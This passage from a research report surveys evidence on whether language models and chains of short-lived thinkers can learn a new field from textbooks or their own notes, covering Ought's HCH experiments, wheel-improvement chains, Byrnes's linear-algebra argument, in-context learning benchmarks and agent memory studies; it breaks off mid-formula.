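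A critic of HCH gave an 85% probability that Ought would fail to demonstrate anything roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with a structure like strong HCH. Everyone involved had to be unfamiliar with the material and have at most 30 minutes. Before working through the alternating and translation problems, the critic would have put the probability of failure at 50 to 60%, partly because such a demonstration might be hard to organise even if it was possible.

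A researcher who was more hopeful about amplification also didn't expect a small group to solve such an exercise without extra tricks. He thought amplification might work anyway, because a small group might fail only for lack of people. Suppose a student who has read the book needs five hours for the exercise (an invented figure). Ought's SAT questions took 6 to 24 times as long in a tree as they did for one person. At that rate, the exercise would take 30 to 120 hours, or 60 to 240 people with half an hour each. This estimate leaves out the time they would spend learning from the book and assumes that overhead doesn't rise with difficulty.

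The extra tricks would let a few people do the work of a much larger tree. Software can record what a person did with a question and repeat it when an identical question comes up. Ought's engineer Derek Elkins tried this with the lambda calculus, a very small programming language. After he had worked through two short expressions by asking and answering questions, the software could evaluate any other expression without help, because evaluation in that language repeats the same few steps. Some steps in a textbook exercise are also repetitive, such as looking up a definition or checking a line of algebra. Choosing which theorem to try is much less repetitive, so stored answers would help less, and a model would have to learn to make the choice.

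The same researcher pointed out that Ought tended to pick experiments whose success would support a case for safe AI, rather than experiments whose failure would show that factored cognition can't work. The textbook exercise was of the first kind. If strangers with half an hour each had solved it, that would have been strong evidence against the critics, but a failure by a few dozen people would have been only weak evidence about what a tree of a million people could do.

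There seems to be no public demonstration that people have met the target. Ought's list of the project's results doesn't include one. The last experiment with people on the list is from January 2020 and tested judging arguments, and the 2022 items are a tutorial and a programming tool for language models. By then Ought had turned to Elicit, an AI research assistant, which one of Ought's founders described as another way to pursue decomposition. The critic's prediction therefore appears to have come true, but this doesn't confirm the critic's reasoning, because Ought moved on without reporting a serious attempt to meet the target.

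Language models haven't clearly met the target either. In an early experiment, EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers, had OpenAI's GPT-3 split up arithmetic that it couldn't otherwise do. Anyone can specify that task in advance, like the multiplication at the start of this report. Current models can solve hard textbook exercises, but they learned the subjects in training, whereas Ought's condition was that nobody involved know the material.

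The *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a 2026 contest, comes closer to the writing part of the target. Entrants tried to write down techniques that would help a language model answer true-or-false algebra questions, and the organisers tested the entries on private questions. The organisers planned to ask for a proof or counterexample as well in a later stage. A good entry would be a textbook in the sense used here, since it would help with problems its writer never saw. But the entrants had far more than half an hour to think, and the models may already have been able to do a good deal of algebra.

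### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Psychologists who study how culture develops have run better-controlled chains than Relay, in which each person learns from the one before and then tries to make or improve something. In 2019, researchers in Britain and France did this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, and participants tried to make the wheel reach the bottom as fast as possible.

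Fourteen chains of five French students took part in the basic version. Each student had five tries and saw the settings and results of the previous student's last two. Students earned more money if they did well and if their successor did well, so they had a reason to leave something useful behind. Afterwards they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds on average to roll down the track, and the fifth students' took about 25. The best possible time was about 23, so the chains had made roughly 70% of the possible improvement. But the average score on the test of understanding was 4.6 out of ten for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

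Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the centre, and it gets a better start if they are arranged unevenly in the right way. Students in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding again hardly changed, though the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test.

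Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both effects. Fifteen received a theory about the distance of the weights from the centre, 17 one about balance, and 18 something irrelevant. Students with a theory about one effect did better on questions about that effect and worse on questions about the other. They mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they rarely saw what the other effect could do. Students without any theory who happened to try only one kind of wheel had similar gaps in their understanding.

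This should worry a team that writes its own textbook, because a partly correct explanation can stop later readers from trying the things that would show what it leaves out. In this experiment the harm and the benefit cancelled out because there were only two effects to learn. The researchers expected a bigger loss in problems with many effects.

The test of understanding is more relevant here than the speed of the wheel, because students had to predict how wheels they had not built would behave, which is close to what competence in a field means. The chains produced a nearly optimal wheel, but later students were no better at these predictions than earlier ones. If the next task had been to design a different vehicle, the fifth student would probably have had little advantage over the first.

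Other researchers dispute how much this result shows. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a disagreement about whether people need to reason about causes to develop technology, which researchers have investigated using different versions of the wheel. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, another study with a similar set-up found that understanding did speed up improvement. So the first experiment shows that a chain of people can improve something without understanding it, but not that understanding is useless.

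How much people can work out from a finished product also matters. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports a basket-making experiment in which teaching was useful but not essential. People could look at a basket and reason about how to make one. The paper predicts that this gets harder as the workings of an object become less obvious. A mathematical theorem can be much harder to work back from than a basket, since its statement may give no hint of how anyone thought of it.

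### More than one learner can take in

The wheel students inherited only eight numbers, for the four weights on each of two wheels, and two times. Like the six totals in Prize Strings, these fit easily into a short note however many people have worked on the problem.

A field contains far more than that, and each learner will probably miss some of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chain must pass on 20 knots and that each learner masters 90% of the knots someone can show him. If each learner has only one teacher, any knot he misses is lost to everyone after him. The first learner knows 18 knots, the second about 16 and the tenth only seven. If each learner can instead go to five people from the previous generation, who have missed different knots, at least one of them can nearly always show him the knot he needs. Each learner then knows about 18 knots, however long the chain gets.

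Experiments give some support to the idea that more teachers help. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which people passed on things like paper airplanes, baskets and solutions to hard problems. Improvements were more likely to build up in larger or partly connected groups, and when people could teach each other or use language.

A tree of short-lived thinkers could copy this arrangement by asking five helpers about the same topic instead of one. But the calculation about knots holds only if the five teachers missed different things, and five copies of one person who had all read the same chapter would probably miss many of the same points. Five sets of notes also take longer to read than one, and some Relay players ran out of time on a single document.

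## Tests of whether a language model can learn a field from a textbook it is given

A language model's weights don't change while it is in use, so it starts every session in the same state. A model given a textbook on a subject missing from its training is therefore in much the same position as a new short-lived thinker who inherits a field's written knowledge. The model's task is easier in one way, because someone who knew the subject wrote its textbook. If models can't learn from a good textbook, short-lived thinkers are unlikely to learn from one they wrote themselves.

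### A model that has never met linear algebra

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He strongly predicted that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or go on to develop the subject further.

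His argument starts from how the concepts depend on one another. A textbook might explain that a row operation on a matrix has the same effect as multiplying by an elementary matrix. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix or a row operation is can't understand this, and the sentences that explain those terms use other unfamiliar terms.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it makes a forward pass, running the text through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the layers below. Making progress on eigenvectors requires some grasp of matrix multiplication, which in turn requires some grasp of matrices. Byrnes thinks that a model given a textbook on these ideas would have to work them out in order, layer by layer, and would run out of layers.

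The model uses the same weights for every token it writes, so the textbook stays as unintelligible to it as before, and so does anything it has written about the textbook. A human student may also find the book unintelligible on the first day, but her brain changes as she studies, and a few weeks later she understands it. Byrnes adds that if she could send her notes back to herself on the first day, she would still need weeks of study. At every handover in a chain of short-lived thinkers, the next thinker likewise receives notes without having done the study needed to understand them.

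Byrnes makes a similar point with Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who receives a database with the useful knowledge from a thousand textbooks. When asked to invent a cheaper lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light, Grog finds a rule about how much energy a reflected laser pulse can safely have, but he doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. The members of a team would have the modern education that Grog lacks, but Byrnes thinks that someone from today would be just as helpless with the textbooks of 2100.

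He accepts that models might learn as much from their context as people can learn in about a minute, and that they are good at combining ideas from their training. His claim is only about whole structures of new concepts that rest on other new concepts.

### Whether writing can make up for fixed weights

Byrnes's main critic in the discussion replied that written reasoning removes the limit on depth. Each new token goes back in at the bottom layer, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes in sequence, and each can build on the results of earlier passes. Once the model had worked out what a matrix does, it could write a short explanation and rely on it from then on.

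Byrnes answered that a good textbook already contains such explanations, so the model's own reasoning only makes the textbook longer. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra.

But a forward pass may need to take in far less than that. Suppose the question is whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The model can copy the rule for multiplying a row, work out 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and write that down. It does the same with the other row and gets (3, 3). This is three times (1, 1), so the answer is yes. No pass needed more than one rule and a few numbers. This is Christiano's argument about formal rules, applied to forward passes instead of people. Byrnes's argument is much more convincing for a problem that doesn't mention eigenvectors, where the model has to notice that they would help.

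The critic also pointed out that a model stores the results of each layer as it reads, and that later passes can consult them. After the model reads a good explanation of matrices, these stored activations might hold a rich representation of the concept and work much like updated weights. But both men agreed that information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one. Only the top layers of later passes can use what the top layers work out, unless the model puts it into words. The stored activations therefore don't remove the limit on depth by themselves, and a token carries much less information than the activations that produced it.

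Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success, could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to try several analogies, and to notice when one hasn't helped. The critic admitted that current models were bad at this and that the process might be messy and very inefficient, though the human invention of linear algebra was too.

Both sides would expect a model to find a fact in a supplied text, follow a supplied rule, and combine ideas from its training. They would disagree about a subject in which many new concepts build on one another. If Byrnes is right, performance should collapse beyond a certain number of layers of concepts, however long the model reasons, and training the weights on the subject should restore it. If his critic is right, longer reasoning should let the model handle more layers before performance collapses, and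 so should practice at learning other unfamiliar subjects from text. A test with thousands of independent new facts would do little to settle the disagreement.

Byrnes said nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. Existing tests differ greatly in how new the material was to the model.

### Translating from one grammar book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to translate a language from a single book. They chose Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesian Papua that barely appears on the web. *Cartridges* (2025), which reuses the test, lists the main materials as a full grammar book, a word list and 375 translated sentences.

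Tanzer and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their sequences of letters matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. These early results seemed promising for learning from textbooks.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) then tested which parts of the book had helped. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its grammar explanations separately. Their scoring method also takes word order into account, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2023.

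| Material in the prompt | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations of grammar | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book, but they helped less than a plain word list. The model did translate into Kalamang better with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues found that this could be explained by how many of the test's words appeared in each prompt. The model seems to have translated mostly by matching words and phrases.

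The book's explanations helped very little, but this is weak support for Byrnes because hardly any of the concepts were new to the model. Kalamang's vocabulary was new, but the model had presumably read plenty of linguistics and knew what a verb suffix or an object marker was. The book may also be a poor textbook for this purpose, because its author wrote it for linguists rather than learners.

Another test by Aycock and colleagues supports that explanation. The model had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a version with some of the words moved. It did best when given both the examples and a compact summary of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order. So the model could make some use of grammar when the task called for it and the grammar was in a convenient form.

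According to *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), later research again found that extra grammar did not improve translation, and that asking models to reason step by step made it worse. Those models may have had no practice at this kind of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) explores whether training could help. It trains models to translate using supplied material and tests them on languages left out of the training, including Kalamang, Dinka and Wolof.

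### Invented languages and invented laws

A model may have seen any real language before, so Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages with random vocabularies. They gave the model a complete set of rules for translating sentences from one language into the other. One rule might move the verb to the end, as in Japanese, and another might translate a single word. Most sentences had only one correct translation, so they could score the model by counting exact matches.

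OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. It could clearly follow grammatical rules it had just been given, which Petty and colleagues present as evidence against Aycock and colleagues' conclusion. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from dozens of rules to several thousand, about the size needed for a human language. It also dropped noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words.

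Looking things up seems to have been the main difficulty, since the models tended to choose the wrong word, invent one, or leave a word untranslated, while changing the word order made hardly any difference. A tree of short-lived thinkers could probably avoid many of these mistakes by giving each word to a separate worker, and a short program could do the whole translation. The test is also weak evidence for or against Byrnes's claim, because the new words did not depend on one another and the grammar used familiar categories such as nouns and verbs.

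*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of material. Experts wrote or collected 500 texts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have, such as the laws of a fictional country, the rules of a new game, or measurements from an experiment. They set 1,899 tasks that required this knowledge. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of late 2025 solved an average of 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

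These scores look worse than they are. Tasks had an average of 16.6 requirements each, and a model got credit for a task only if it met all of them. If the requirements were independent (they probably aren't), a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Some requirements were about format, and GPT-5.1 made format errors in about 35% of its failures. Newer models have probably improved on these results.

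When models failed, the necessary information was always in the text they were given. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the text in 55% of its failures and misapplied something in 62% (many failures involved both). In one task, a user wanted an urgent drone delivery of dangerous goods and asked for a command that did not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the workflow it offered instead left out the compulsory airspace request, which was in the manual.

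All the models solved more than 29% of the tasks about supplied laws and regulations, but most solved less than 15% of those about new mathematical systems. On average, they solved about 12% of the tasks that required them to find a pattern in data or work within a simulation. The gap between the legal and mathematical tasks is roughly what Byrnes would expect if new mathematics contains deeper structures of concepts than new regulations do. But Dou and colleagues did not measure that depth, and mathematical tasks may be harder for other reasons.

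GPT-5.1's score rose only from 21.2% to 23.7% when the model reasoned for longer. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods of helping models with these tasks and found limited gains over supplying the whole text.

### Programming languages that almost nobody uses

When a model writes a program, it can run the code to find out whether it has misunderstood something. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets models 80 programming problems in each of five languages invented largely as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which move along a row of numbers and change them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count.

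Leading models could solve all the problems in Python. In unusual programming languages, with full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any language, even after five rounds of seeing what its program had done and trying again. None of the five models solved any problems in Whitespace. Three worked examples raised the average score by less than one percentage point.

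Examples seem to help more with a language that resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* reports that examples raised accuracy in Pyth, which is based on Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six models on four of the same joke languages, including Whitespace, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. The models had a workspace where they could edit files, run code and keep testing it. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives the scores. GPT-5.4, which had managed 11% at best in the earlier tests, solved 99.7% of the problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%.

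GPT-5.4 had the same weights in both studies, so fixed weights can't explain its earlier failures. The strongest models usually wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly, then tested and corrected those programs. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, scores fell by up to 63 percentage points.

To write such a program, a model has to work out how the unfamiliar language behaves, but it can work out one rule at a time and let the computer apply it. This result is hopeful for factored cognition, because short-lived thinkers might master a new field in the same way, by translating it into one they know. This might work even for linear algebra, since much of it reduces to arithmetic on lists of numbers.

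However, the models' training data did include a little of these languages. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public GitHub repositories tagged with Brainfuck and 125 with Whitespace, compared with 684,596 for Python. The models' training had also covered basic concepts such as loops and variables. They only had to learn an awkward new way to express familiar ideas, whereas Byrnes is asking about learning new ones.

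*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) compared learning during use with training the weights, using the task of writing programs in Cangjie, a new general-purpose language. An agent that explored the documentation and tested its code did significantly better than models given extra training on the language, and better than models that were only given relevant passages. This seems to go against Byrnes, though a little extra training on a small amount of text may be a poor substitute for the training that gave the models their understanding of other languages, and Cangjie shares many ideas with those languages.

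### Studying before the questions arrive

In most of these tests, the model received the text and the question together, whereas a student usually studies before seeing the questions. In *Machine Studying* (2026), Li, Battle and Khattab proposed that AI researchers treat studying in advance as a problem in its own right. They define machine studying as work that a system does on itself, using a body of text but without seeing the tasks, that later helps it make fewer mistakes or answer faster. The system may train its weights, write material to put in its context window, or change the software around the model.

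Short-lived thinkers who write a textbook also don't know which questions later thinkers will have to answer. In Li and colleagues' first version of the test, an agent has to learn to use a large software library from only its internal code, and is then given conceptual questions and programming tasks. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) extends the idea to collections of documents and tools, and compares fixed methods of preparation with agents that choose what to prepare.

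*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much various study methods gain from real textbooks. The study material was 11 physics textbooks, with about six million tokens and some 2,000 exercises. Some methods trained the model's weights on this material, and others had the model write advice for itself. The tests were 88 hard textbook exercises removed from the study material and 90 problems from physics and astronomy olympiads.

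Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model. The best method raised its success on the textbook exercises from 17% to 35%, but on the olympiad problems only from 0% to 7%. The model solved all of the olympiad problems when it received guidance on which of the textbooks' concepts and formulas to use, and in what order. It had eight attempts at each problem in all these tests.

Chen and colleagues kept only the olympiad problems that Qwen3-8B failed without guidance and solved with it, which guaranteed the scores of 0% and 100%. The guidance was also unusually good, because a stronger model wrote it with access to the solution. With guidance from a different model, Qwen3-8B solved 62%.

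Even so, the gap between 7% and 62% is large. Once the model knew which ideas to use, it could often carry out the steps, just as Gick and Holyoak's students solved the tumour puzzle after a hint that the story about the general was relevant. Studying the books did not teach the model to choose those ideas itself. Nobody on a team of short-lived thinkers could write the guidance, because none of them would have seen the solution.

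Methods that trained the weights solved between 3% and 6% of the olympiad problems, no better than the 3% and 7% solved by methods that only wrote advice. This test therefore shows no sign of the advantage Byrnes expects from changing the weights. He could fairly reply that physics was not new to the model, and that a human physicist does far more than a few thousand exercises in years of training.

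A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 40% of the olympiad problems on its first attempt and 63% with guidance. The best of three study methods raised its score from 40% to 43%, and another lowered it to 33%.

### Mathematical proofs and models trained on old texts

In 2026, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures. The models had trained on the surrounding mathematics, including related theorems and many earlier attempts. The proofs therefore show that models can extend a field they already know, but not that they could have learned it from textbooks in their context windows.

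They do have some bearing on Byrnes's argument. A long proof introduces intermediate results and then builds on them, so the model has to rely on statements that were not in its training data. This suggests that a model can probably build on at least some new material without a change in its weights. Byrnes could still say that the material consisted of new combinations of familiar concepts, which he never thought models were bad at.

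Models trained only on old texts come closer to his experiment. Hermann Grassmann and Arthur Cayley developed much of linear algebra in the middle of the nineteenth century, so a model trained only on earlier writing would know little or nothing about it. But much less text survives from before then than a modern model needs, so if the model failed to learn from a textbook, this might only show that the model was weak. A later cut-off date allows more training text but leaves fewer important ideas for the model to learn.

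In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model trained on English texts from before 1931. They tested whether models of this kind could learn to write Python, which did not exist until about sixty years later, from a few example programs in the context window. The models did much worse than models trained on text from the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. Models trained on the web have already read a great deal of code, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from the older-text models being weaker and how much from programming being new to them.

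The programs the models got right were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is far from learning to program, but the model did have to connect an unfamiliar notation with the idea that decoding undoes encoding, which people understood long before 1931.

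## Tests of whether language models improve by keeping their own notes

A team in a new field would have no textbook author to decide what a learner needs to know, so it would have to work that out for itself. Since 2023, AI researchers have tested a modest version of this with language models. The model tries many separate tasks, starting each with the same weights and no memory of the others, but it can write notes for later attempts. Two systems from 2023 established this approach. Reflexion stored the model's written criticisms of its own attempts, and Voyager, which played Minecraft, stored pieces of program code for reuse.

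Most later systems follow the same four-step loop. The model reads the notes that seem relevant to a task, then attempts it. The attempt may be checked by a test program, against an answer key or by the same model in another role. Finally, the model writes a new note, changes an old one or leaves the notes as they are.

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model improving by using its own notes. The task was to create a private project on a copy of GitLab, a website for sharing code, and add two people to it. The model succeeded in one of eight attempts. One trap was a link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators", which leads to GitLab's documentation instead of the page for adding members. After comparing the eight attempts, the model wrote a note explaining what the link was, how to send the invitations properly and what to check afterwards. It then retrieved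 this note for four similar tasks, with eight attempts at each, and succeeded in all 32 attempts, whereas it had failed all 32 without notes.

A note of a few sentences made a large difference here, but the later tasks were very similar to the first one. The note records how one website works, which is closer to storing a fact than to becoming competent in a field.

### When rewriting makes notes worse

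In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a model that keeps rewriting its notes into general lessons as it gains experience can do worse than it would with no notes.

Their clearest experiment used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without notes. It then went through the same puzzles one at a time, was given the correct solutions, and updated its notes of general lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds it could solve only a little over half of them.

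The solutions were all correct, so they did not cause the problem. When the model wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least some of the time. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten passes.

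To find out which part of the process did the damage, they restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes:

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

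In these figures, forbidding rewriting gained only about 7 points, and also hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. A model that reads a faulty lesson seems to repeat the fault in the next one it writes, much as the students who inherited a partial theory of the wheel built wheels that fitted the theory.

The raw records, which show what the model tried and what happened, did best. When the model could either keep the records or turn them into lessons, it mostly kept the records, and it generally did better than when it had to write lessons every time. Raw records also did well in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of chores without notes, 90% with all the raw records and between 58% and 85% with various kinds of written lessons. Lessons sometimes did better elsewhere,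 but usually only slightly.

However, a team can't simply keep everything, because its records would grow as fast as its work and no short-lived thinker could read more than a tiny part of them. Zhang and colleagues accept that, for this reason, agents will eventually need general lessons.

More capable models had the same trouble, even when they could inspect, revise and delete their notes as they saw fit. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved:

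| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Measuring the fall from the best point on an uneven curve exaggerates it, and Claude Sonnet 5 still finished ahead of where it started. But two of the four models finished well below their scores without notes. In the simple chain model, poor notes could only waste the reader's time, but here they also misled the reader. The length of the notes doesn't seem to explain the fall, since padding the model's input to about 790,000 tokens changed its accuracy by less than four points. A program designed to improve the model's instructions recovered part of the loss by telling the model to distrust its notes.

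### Comparing several attempts before writing a note

Song and colleagues found the same rise and fall in scores with two earlier methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, whose collections of notes kept growing. They had GPT-5.6 Sol work through 400 programming tasks and tested it at intervals on the first 50 and on 50 others that it never studied. Both methods helped at first, but by the end the model scored lower with either method than without notes, on both the old tasks and the new ones.

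Their own method, Hippo, finished at 86% on the old tasks and 82% on the new ones, 24 and 22 points above the better of the two earlier methods. It used 83 notes, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank.

Hippo makes eight attempts at each task with the same notes. A judge then looks for failures and lucky successes, in which the answer was right but the reasoning was not. The model writes a short reflection on each of these, compares all eight attempts and drafts one lesson, including when it applies. Before storing the lesson, the model compares it with related notes. It can add and delete notes but can't edit them.

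Song and colleagues tested which of these steps mattered on WebArena, a set of 764 tasks on copies of real websites. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 64.2% of attempts without notes. Lessons drawn from each attempt separately lowered the success rate to 61.3%. Comparing the attempts raised it to 70.1% when the model could only add notes, and to 72.9% when it could also delete them. When the model could repeatedly rewrite its notes, the success rate fell to 54.6%. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model with more freedom to rewrite its notes may end up with worse ones.

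The judge on WebArena had the correct answers, which a team in a new field would lack. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the judge did not see the answers, and Hippo still raised success from 81.5% to 88.5%. This result is encouraging, but GPT-5.6 Sol already has extensive knowledge of software, so it can often identify a sensible repair. In a field new to everyone, the judge would start with no more knowledge than the workers.

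A more worrying result for such a team is that notes helped much less when they came from tasks that no attempt had solved. On WebArena, notes from tasks on which all eight attempts had failed raised success on later tasks by only 3.3 points on average. Notes from tasks with both failures and successes raised it by 13 to 56 points, depending on the mix. Poor notes may not fully explain the difference, because tasks that resemble a hopeless one are probably harder to begin with. But when every attempt fails, comparing them can't show what a successful attempt would have done differently.

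People who are new to a field fail at most of its problems. They could build a curriculum by trial and error, finding problems that a few of them get right, writing notes on those and moving on to slightly harder ones. This would work as long as the field has problems at every level of difficulty and the team can tell when it has solved one.

If the team can recognise a correct answer, it can also solve many tasks without notes by retrying. On four of the five websites, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts on average, but it solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. With Hippo's notes, it succeeded in about 72% of attempts on the same sites. The notes are more useful when there is time for only one attempt, or when nobody can tell which of eight answers is right. Song and colleagues recommend that future studies compare every note-keeping method with simple retries,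 which seems a good rule for factored cognition too.

### Problems unlike the ones in the notes

A field needs notes that help with problems the writer never saw. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains on new questions. Its system stores procedures as written instructions, with program code where useful. When an answer is wrong, the model decides which procedure was most at fault and rewrites it, or creates a new one if the old one keeps failing.

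Using Gemini 3.1 Flash, the system studied 788 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from experts in many subjects. It then answered 38.7% of 342 other questions from the exam correctly, compared with 17.9% when it could retrieve procedures but not improve them or add new ones. On GAIA, a test of research and everyday assistance, it scored 66.0% when it could make these changes and 52.3% when it couldn't.

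*Memento-Skills* seems to contradict the evidence that rewriting does harm. One likely reason for the difference is that the system can test each change and restore the old version if the new one fails. It also changes one procedure at a time instead of revising a whole collection of advice. For a team of short-lived thinkers, this suggests giving each note a test that every new version has to pass, as programmers do with software.

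The gains depended on how similar the new questions were to the old ones. The system began with five procedures and built up 41 from GAIA and 235 from Humanity's Last Exam. During the test, it never used most of the procedures it had improved on GAIA, because no test question was similar enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, which groups its questions by subject, a procedure from one biology question often helped with others. The procedures may have contained more about how to search and check than about biology.

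The system's learning curve also flattened. Its success rate on the questions it was studying rose from 30.8% to 54.5% over three rounds of revision, with the largest gain in the first. Because it was retrying the same questions after feedback, the curve measures how well it corrected its mistakes, and only the separate test shows how much carried over to other questions.

*EMMA* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes help with unfamiliar software. The system stores advice on how to divide up a task, instructions for specialised helpers and procedures for common kinds of problem. After each failure, it decides which of these needs correcting, makes one small change and tries the task again. It learned from 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and could not change its notes after that.

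EMMA completed an average of 84.2% of new tasks with familiar apps across five models, compared with 72.3% for the best of four rival methods. On tasks that needed an app it had never used, the figures were 73.8% and 67.4%, a gap about half as large. Niu and colleagues compared EMMA with other ways of learning from the same tasks, not with the same models without notes, so these figures don't show how much of the success was due to notes.

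*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a controller that learns when to consult notes and how many to retrieve, and compares it with models that have no notes. In one set of tests with GPT-4.1-mini, success on ALFWorld's household chores rose from 43.3% without notes to 67.9% with the controller, and success on simulated science tasks rose from 28% to 38%. The gains were below three percentage points on each of four other tests, which covered planning, general knowledge, web searches and GAIA. ALFWorld has only six types of chore, so a plan for heating one object and putting it away will soon be useful for another, while notes on one trivia question rarely help with the next.

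Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence about new types of task in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*. They sorted ALFWorld's chores into easy and hard types and gave a small model raw records of similar chores, mostly from a scripted expert. Without records, the model completed none of the hard chores. With four records from a collection that included hard types, it completed 65%. When the collection contained only easy types, it completed 7%, even though the hard chores are often made up of steps that also appear in the easy ones. The gap was smaller on simulated science tasks, where success on hard tasks rose from 5% to 18–23% with the full collection and to 7–18% with records of easy tasks alone.

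These were small models, and a stronger one would probably combine the steps better. Still, all this evidence suggests that notes help a lot when the next problem resembles an earlier one and much less when it doesn't. The longest learning curves cover only about 400 tasks. Games whose rules players must discover, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, would make a harder test. Researchers could have a model play dozens of them, then compare its performance on a new game with and without its notes from the others.

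### Whether notes can replace learning

There may be a reason in principle why notes help less with new problems. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, point out that a model with fixed weights is exactly as competent without its notes in its thousandth session as in its first, though the agent may do much better with them. They compare the notes to a diary, which helps only when its owner consults it.

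That much follows from the weights being fixed. Their stronger claim is that such an agent can need far more examples than a model that learns in its weights, if the problems combine ideas in new ways. Suppose a field has k basic ideas and each problem combines two of them. The number of possible pairs is N = k(k − 1)/2. The agent has stored solved examples of n pairs and always gets those right. On any other pair, its accuracy is at most a, whichever examples it looks up. Its overall accuracy is then at most

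n/N + (1 − n/N) × a.

To reach a target accuracy t, it therefore needs at least

n = N × (t − a)/(1 − a)

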